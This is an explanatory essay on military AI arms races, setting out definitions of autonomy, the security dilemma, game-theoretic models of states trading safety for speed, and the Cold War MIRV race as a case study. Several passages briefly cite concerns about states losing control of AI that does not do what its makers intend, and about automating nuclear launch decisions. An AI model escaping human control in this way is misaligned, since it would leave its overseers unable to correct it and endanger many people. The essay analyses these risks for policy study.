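# Arms races in military AI: does deploying at the same time as a rival bring lasting advantage or shared risk?

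## What a military AI arms race is, and the positions people take on it

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. In a military AI arms race, they add artificial intelligence to their armed forces, anything from software that proposes targets to weapons that pick and attack targets themselves. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, though Russia and Ukraine are already using such systems against each other.

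People disagree about what each side gets from a military AI arms race. One state may gain a lasting advantage, meaning a lead that lasts long enough, despite the rival's response, to change the outcome of a war or negotiation. Or the leads may cancel out and leave both sides with shared risks that can harm everyone regardless of who is ahead, such as an accidental war or a weapon its owner no longer controls.

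Armed forces used AI long before anyone spoke of an arms race. In the late 1980s the American military developed a program called DART to plan the transport of people and supplies. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) dates the strategic turn to 2017. That April the Pentagon created Project Maven to speed up its use of machine learning, and in July China published a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy.

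### Degrees of autonomy

Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems, such as the Maven Smart System that U.S. Central Command has used in recent operations, sort information or recommend actions while a human formally decides. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that commanders use such software when choosing targets. Operators then attack those targets with weapons that may or may not be autonomous.

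The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take this as the best example of a view that many states, the Red Cross and many campaigners share. Under this definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. Landmines qualify. So do the automatic close-in guns that the US Navy put on its ships in the 1980s, because they detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

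The definition therefore takes in a good deal of old machinery, and "is it autonomous?" turns out to be a poor question. Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is: how much discretion it has in selecting and attacking. Narrower definitions have their own trouble. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would develop none. A state can disarm on paper that way. Two rivals could each deny that they are racing, and each be right by its own definition. (Negotiators in Geneva needed about a decade to agree even on a rough characterisation.)

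### What counts as a race

Military AI may well not meet a stricter definition of an arms race than the one above. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 that two or more nations are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

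Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test and concluded that there was no AI arms race. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. An item that small cannot push total military spending into Wallace's range. But the figure is six years old, and a share of a budget does not measure how fast the item is growing. AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles because it is part of other programmes.

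Scharre considers the spending race a myth but the dangers real. He borrows a looser sense of "arms race" from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other and neither ends up ahead. Armed forces could compete on speed in the same way, with each side automating more decisions to keep pace with the other and both losing human control.

### The security dilemma

States can end up arming against each other even when none of them wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained that states must protect themselves because no world government will, and that many of the ways they do so make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbours, but Britain before the First World War had no such option. It needed a navy big enough to keep its sea lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut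 off German trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers concluded that it could only be meant for attacking Britain. Jervis thought they were partly right about the German fleet but worried too little about the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

Arming can still be useful. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whose argument Scharre retells, pointed out that making a rival less secure can bring benefits, such as deterring it. But the rival's response may leave the military balance unchanged and both sides poorer, or bring in a worse kind of war. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own programme. Gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither army much advantage.

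The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack relative to defending with current technology. Suppose, for example, that 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar of attacking force. If one state adds $100 million of weapons, its rival needs to spend $50 million to feel as safe as before, the first state responds with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking until total spending levels off at about $200 million. If the offset costs $1.50 instead, the same initial spending leads to responses of $150 million, then $225 million, with no natural end. The balance also matters in a crisis, because when striking first gives an advantage, each government has to fear that the other is about to do it.

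Jervis's other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If so, a state can arm to protect itself without frightening others. He combined the two variables in a table of four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may still find enough security |
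| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis found no perfect case of the doubly dangerous world, though he thought Europe before 1914 came close. He placed most of history in the top right, where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender in Europe, but leaders wrongly believed that attacking had the advantage and planned accordingly. Jervis thought Europe could have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

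Military AI almost certainly belongs in the top row. For Jervis, the clearest physical sign that a weapon is defensive is that it cannot move, like a fort, which can hold ground but not take it. Software has no such sign. A program that recognises vehicles for a fixed gun can do the same for a drone that crosses the border, and an update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count". Much of it also has a civilian version. *Dual Use Deception* argues that the harder it is to tell a military technology from its civilian version, the more monitoring an arms control agreement needs to detect cheating.

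Offensive and defensive autonomous forces are much harder to tell apart than tanks and forts. GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described the plan to field thousands of autonomous systems as a "denial defense". The plan is meant to inflict prohibitive losses on a Chinese assault on the chain of islands off China's coast. He may well mean it, but a Chinese planner who looks at the same drones can't see the intention in them. Range and basing still offer some evidence. Jervis, for example, allowed that short-range aircraft suit defence better than long-range ones.

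It is unclear whether AI favours the attacker or the defender. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it often favours the attacker, partly because operators of critical infrastructure can leave known software flaws unpatched for years. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) holds that the advantage from AI hacking tools is not predetermined and will vary by tool. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance. These arguments are largely about cyberattacks and may not apply to drones or missiles. The example of 1914 suggests that commanders' beliefs about the balance could matter as much as the balance itself.

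### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists reduce the situation to one choice. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are invented, and the basic result depends only on how they rank.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
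| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so it doesn't have to predict what B will do, or even distrust it. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

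Officials reasoned this way well before the game had a name. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

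*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a modern version. A defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones and deploying them rapidly, and the four outcomes rank in the same order as in the table. But an AI model wrote the scenario to fit the game, so it is not evidence that real ministers face these payoffs.

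### Two questions that decide the dispute

Whether an arms race in military AI brings lasting advantage or shared risk depends on how much a country gains by racing while its rival does not, how long that gain lasts, and how much harm falls on both sides. Much of the disagreement about military AI comes from different estimates of these.

Suppose a state that races alone gets a payoff of 5 while its lead lasts and 1 once the rival has caught up. If the lead covers a share *f* of the period that matters, the state's average payoff is 5*f* + 1(1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*f*. That exceeds the 3 from mutual restraint only if *f* is more than one half. With a shorter lead, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. A state without that trust still races, because if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The obstacle to restraint is then fear of being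 cheated, which good inspections could in principle remove.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson also give counterexamples. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories and unwritten know-how. Military AI probably combines knowledge that leaks quickly with skills that are harder to copy. A rival can copy a model more easily than an army's ability to use it, and Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describes the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition" for roughly this reason.

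To include harm, suppose each racing programme lowers both states' payoffs by *h*, the expected harm from accidents and unwanted escalation. Against a rival that holds back, racing yields 5 − *h* and restraint yields 3. Against a rival that races, racing yields 1 − 2*h*, since there are now two programmes, and restraint yields −*h*. Racing is the better choice in both cases only if *h* is below 1. If *h* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to race only if the other doesn't, as in the game of Chicken. Above 2, neither state should race, even without a treaty. A government that races because its rival does is therefore in effect assuming that *h* is small.

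Scharre gives two reasons to think it may not be. One is speed. Automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where prices swing sharply before anyone can react. Regulators now halt trading automatically when that happens, but two states at war have no regulator to step in. The other reason is skipped testing. Under schedule pressure, the American V-22 Osprey programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

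The Osprey case is limited evidence that an arms race creates shared risk. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the haste did not require a rival, and the crash hurt only the side that had tested poorly. Poor testing becomes a shared risk when the system that fails can start or widen a fight.

### Four positions

People who see no race worth worrying about mostly doubt that racing brings much gain. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading AI companies are pursuing profit rather than building weapons, and that the statistics conflict so much that selective use of them can support any account of who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson agree that nobody can win, since there is no finish line, but they think the harm could be catastrophic.

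Others accept the rivalry and want to manage its dangers. Scharre told Rodriguez that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic given what armed forces stand to gain, and that states need "circuit breakers" instead. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) had earlier urged the United States to both compete and cooperate with China.

A third camp wants states to agree to restrain themselves. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter, quoted by Scharre, that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. The payoff table supports this camp's position, since mutual restraint beats mutual racing by 3 to 1, but its members have to show that each side could check whether the other was complying.

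Others would race for dominance. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan states dominance as its goal, and Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, wrote in the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. The case for racing is strongest if the rival will race regardless, because restraint then earns the 0, and if an early lead could become permanent. Arbel and Tokson, who quote Hegseth to disagree with him, accept that self-improving AI might produce such a lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the other side catch up.

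## Formal models of racing: when rivals give up safety for speed

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how much harm a race must do before a state does better by holding back, and how far each side will cut safety to stay ahead. These models cannot predict what a real government will do, but they show which beliefs a decision to race depends on.

### When racing harms both sides

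The simplest model is the basic two-state game, with *h*, the expected harm from each racing programme, taken off both states' payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −*h*, 5 − *h* |
| **A races** | 5 − *h*, −*h* | 1 − 2*h*, 1 − 2*h* |

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while *h* is below 1. Once *h* exceeds 2, each state does best by holding back, no matter what the other does.

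When *h* is between 1 and 2, the states are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. At *h* = 1.5, a state that races alone gets 3.5 and its rival gets −1.5, but if both race, each gets −2. The rival therefore does better to accept the other's lead than to add a dangerous programme of its own. This means a state can gain by visibly committing itself to racing, because the other then has a reason to hold back. If both commit, both get the worst payoff in the table.

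The Chicken range exists only because a second programme adds to the danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead assume that the danger is the same with one programme or two. They model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and both countries suffer the same harm whether one or both of them rush. This assumption changes the payoff for mutual racing in the table above to 1 − *h*. A state whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in, so it always joins. Once *h* passes 2, mutual restraint also becomes stable, but only if each state expects the other to hold back. The race is then a coordination game, with one good stable outcome and one bad one.

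Abraham and colleagues also calculate a country's gain from rushing while the other doesn't as (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for arriving first and second, and *x* is the chance that the cautious country still arrives first. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 percent, the gain is 2, and any shared loss above 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also bring a high risk of great power war and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

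Military AI is probably closer to Chicken, since some of the harm comes from two automated forces meeting each other. Suppose that when both sides race, each suffers an extra loss *k* from the way their systems interact, as trading programs do in a flash crash. A state with a racing rival then does better by holding back once *h* + *k* exceeds 1, even if *h* is small. Many defence ministries would dispute this, arguing that a slow force facing a fast one invites attack. Cobben and colleagues build that view into their test scenario about strike drones. If both sides accelerate, they live with a constant risk of misfires, but a minister who accepts limits alone fares worse still. Given this scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

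### Repeated choices and slow detection

Weapons programmes run for years, so each state can respond to what the other has done. If we ignore accidents for now, we can model this as an agreement in which both states hold back, but either will race from then on if it catches the other cheating. Each state gets 3 in every period in which both hold back. A state that cheats gets 5 in each period before its rival finds out, and 1 in each period afterwards.

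The result depends on how much governments care about the future. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's, so that at 0.9 a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. If it takes *L* periods to discover cheating, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + 1 × *δ*ᴸ

which simplifies to *δ*ᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

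If cheating is discovered after one period, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain the agreement. If discovery takes three periods, the discount factor must be at least about 0.79, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 a year would keep an agreement if inspectors could catch cheating within three years, but would break it if they needed four. A government could easily be that impatient. If it sees a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, it may act as if its discount factor were 0.8, however much it cares about the country's future.

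Shared harm makes an agreement more robust. With *h* at 0.5, a lone cheat gets 4.5 and each side gets 0 if both race, so the condition becomes *δ*ᴸ ≥ 1/3. If cheating stays hidden for three periods, the agreement then needs a discount factor of about 0.69 to hold, instead of 0.79.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar link between risk and delay in a more detailed model. Two AI companies each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company sees only what the other has released, so it takes time to notice when its rival secretly speeds up.

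If the risk is low, companies cannot sustain a safe pace however short the delay, because they earn more by racing. If it is high, they can sustain one however long the delay. At middling risk, they can do so only if the delay is below a limit. For example, suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Under Fudenberg and Koh's condition, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units of time if the disaster rate is a constant 0.6 whenever AI is ahead of safety. At a disaster rate of 0.9, it is about 0.61, or about seven times as long.

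In the payoff table, mutual racing is always worse than mutual restraint, so the table has no equivalent of the low-risk result. Companies sell what they build, so both can grow richer when both make progress, whereas two rival armies mostly gain nothing when both become stronger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. This seems more plausible for commercial AI than for weapons.

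Quick detection doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing by both companies remains an equilibrium however long detection takes, because neither wants to slow down alone. In all of these calculations, the punishment for cheating is also a return to racing, so one false alarm would start the race that both sides had agreed to avoid.

### Racing to the precipice

In the models so far, each state has either had only two choices or taken the pace of safety research as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which rivals choose how careful to be. The model describes teams trying to build the first transformative AI, but Armstrong and his coauthors say it can apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

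Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At *e* = 0 it values the rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

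Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, with an AI that works with probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

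*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, so there is no disaster.

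People who want one state to dominate could find support in these models, since a state that is far enough ahead has time to be careful. But its lead only improves safety if the government uses that time to take precautions instead of going faster.

#### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues then ask how the danger depends on what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

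| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it cuts fewer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a team that does so wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner has cut corners whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. The paper calls this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

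Their finding is narrower than that label suggests, because openness can be safer when enmity is lower and skill matters little. For example, with two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the same formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When teams know only their own capability, and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is less likely to be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This suggests that a military AI race with more than two serious competitors would be harder to keep safe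 than one between only the United States and China.

### When openness helps

The information result depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome too. Their model has two states competing to build a dangerous new military technology. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is its lead in score and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

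More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing safety for speed is then more likely to change who wins. Researchers see this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily to speed up the work, and it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

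Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. When information is public, two states can learn that they are far apart, which calms the race, or that they are close, which intensifies it. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, two closely matched states that can see each other's capabilities soon become more careful, since luck may decide the race anyway, while states that know only that they are weak keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier paper that states are never worse off knowing nothing than knowing only their own capability, though few governments know so little.

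Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. Yet when the Soviet Union publicly proved its abilities by launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its own space programme. The researchers attribute this difference to how close the two countries were in space technology. That may be right, but historians can usually decide only afterwards whether a gap was large or small.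 The missile race was also about how many weapons each side built, while the model is about how carefully a state introduces a new one.

For most military AI, a small lead in software quality doesn't decide who wins. That puts military AI nearer to the range where openness helps, which is a reason for states to show each other more of what their systems can do.

### When a pause serves self-interest

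In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be much worse, and ask when two states would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races or pauses. A win by a state that races carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a win by a state that pauses carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. The model also includes technological uncertainty, *σ*, and the higher it is, the less a lead in capability matters.

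Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. The table shows both for states that are level with each other.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Each pauses if the other does, when *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would keep to a pause if it trusted the other to do so, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall when the winner gains less or when luck matters more. A pause is thus in a state's own interest when it sees catastrophe as a good deal worse than defeat.

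Unequal states can instead get stuck with the leader pausing while the laggard races. With a lead of 0.2, *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, this happens whenever *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is likely to win anyway and has more to fear from a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a big lead made everyone safer because the leader could cut its precautions just enough to stay ahead, whereas here it can only race or stop.

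Other models suggest that laggards are sometimes more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that deploy technology before learning how to make it safe, finds that a laggard leaves risky technology alone until it catches up if the laggard isn't very capable or the rivalry is moderate. In a related model in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing, but it would be hard to persuade a defence ministry to accept it when the discoveries have military uses.

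The case for a self-interested pause has a serious weakness. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a "pause" by both states is really slow, perfectly safe development, and one of them still gets superintelligence without risk. A real moratorium could delay the benefits for a long time, with no guarantee that the technology would be safe at the end. Adding either problem to the model would make pausing less attractive.

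The 15 percent figure is also the authors' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. None of that affects the algebra, but it matters more for their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which they support mainly with open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. Hegseth's statement in 2026 that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is evidence against this claim.

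### How well the models fit military AI

Most of these models assume a single finish line. Abraham and colleagues have exactly one country develop AGI, and Roussel and colleagues end the game when one state gets superintelligence, though they admit that the loser might carry on. Military AI has no such endpoint, because when an army improves the software that finds vehicles in drone footage, its rival copies or counters the improvement, and both start on the next version. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares national competition in AI to a contest of several events and argues for making resilience and risk management central to it.

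Many small prizes should make each contest safer than one large prize would. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states developing a new fighter jet or tank have little reason to cut corners, even against a bitter rival, because losing would leave them only slightly worse off than winning. In the *Racing to the Precipice* formula, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can maintain complete safety whenever *e* is 0.2 or less.

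Small risks add up, however. If each new system carries a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, then thirty systems carry a 45 percent chance of at least one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks to a model of the AGI race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. War can also set a temporary deadline, because armies have to fight with what they have when it starts. A government that expects war next year may treat a routine upgrade as decisive.

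Military AI has no final prize, so a repeated game models it better than a one-off race. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI may arrive in any round. When its arrival in a given round is very unlikely, the outcome depends almost entirely on the payoffs before it arrives, and restraint can last if both countries gain more per round by both holding back than by both rushing. Each side must still be able to detect cheating. Restraint is also easier to sustain when nobody knows when the contest will end. If both sides knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round.

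The assumption of one winner also fits military AI poorly. Two armies can both field target-recognition software, and the second to get it still gains most of the benefit. In the formula from Abraham and colleagues, that makes *B* nearly as large as *A*, which shrinks the gain from rushing. The exception would be an advance that let one army stop the other from catching up.

Some military AI accidents would harm everyone, but others harm only the state responsible, as when a badly tested aircraft crashes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game closer to the second case, in which both companies can take risks but only the winner can lose its payoff to an accident. In the payoff table, states are no more careful when *h* falls only on the state that races. The thresholds stay at 1 and 2 because each state was already counting only the harm to itself. With *h* at 0.9, both states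 race under either rule, but each ends up with 0.1 if it bears the harm from only its own accidents and −0.8 if it bears the harm from both sides' accidents.

Shared harm from military AI depends less on who wins the race than it does in the models. In the basic version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. That version is closer to military AI, where the weaker army's weapons can start an unwanted fight just as easily as the stronger one's.

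The models also leave out the danger that faster weapons make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which might even lead a state to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The paper acknowledges that AI might decide more rationally than people, and that several nations have given assurances against such a step. But the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as the "dead hand", and the paper suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

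## Multiple-warhead missiles: a Cold War lead that became a shared danger

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several nuclear warheads and could aim them at different targets. These warheads are called MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union had its own within about five years. By the end of the decade, many people in Washington feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

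A MIRVed missile lifts a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, above the atmosphere. The bus aims at one target, releases a warhead, then adjusts its course and releases the next. American officials justified the programme mainly as an answer to the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, since several warheads from one missile can overwhelm a limited number of interceptors. But the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which summarises a classified 1976 history, reports that officials also expected the programme to improve first-strike capability and discussed this widely.

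Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses declassified American records to show that the State Department and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed the country's multiple-warhead missile (MIRV) programme in the late 1960s because they expected it to push the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs too.

### How long the lead lasted

The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. It put three warheads on each Minuteman III land missile and ten or more on each Poseidon submarine missile. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped this would restore some of the nuclear superiority the country had held in the early 1960s. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five years of a new arms agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

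*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, dates the Soviet Union's first deployment of MIRVs to 1974. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, eds., 2016), date it to 1975. The Soviet Union deployed them on submarines in 1977. The American lead therefore lasted four or five years on land and about seven at sea.

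The Soviet Union also gained more from multiple warheads than the United States had, at least on land, because its missiles were bigger. Its three new types carried four, six and eight warheads, and a later version of the largest carried ten. By 1979 it had almost 500 MIRVed land missiles with more than 3,000 warheads, while American land missiles carried about 2,200. Kissinger's forecast was still correct as worded, because the United States had more warheads in total. But he had already changed his mind about the value of that lead. In March 1973 he told an American negotiator that equally good Soviet MIRVs would make "a first strike world again".

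### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, because one might fail or miss. For simplicity, assume two always destroy the silo.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
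| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 333 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up all its missiles and leaves its victim with 500. With three, it destroys all the enemy's missiles and still has 333 of its own, carrying 999 warheads. In general, a missile with *n* warheads can destroy *n*/2 enemy missiles, so an attack can destroy more missiles than it uses once *n* is above two. Each extra warhead also makes a missile a better target, since the enemy still needs only two warheads to destroy it.

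This harms crisis stability even if neither government wants a war. At three warheads per missile, a government that strikes first has 333 missiles left and its rival has none. If each government knows the other can make the same calculation, a false alarm or an aggressive-looking exercise becomes a reason to fire. A government can avoid losing its missiles by launching them as soon as it detects an attack, but then it has less than half an hour to decide whether the warning is real. Podvig's documents show that the Soviet Union was building radars, satellites and a highly automated command system in the 1970s so that it could launch while under attack. An error in that system would have killed Americans as well as Soviet citizens.

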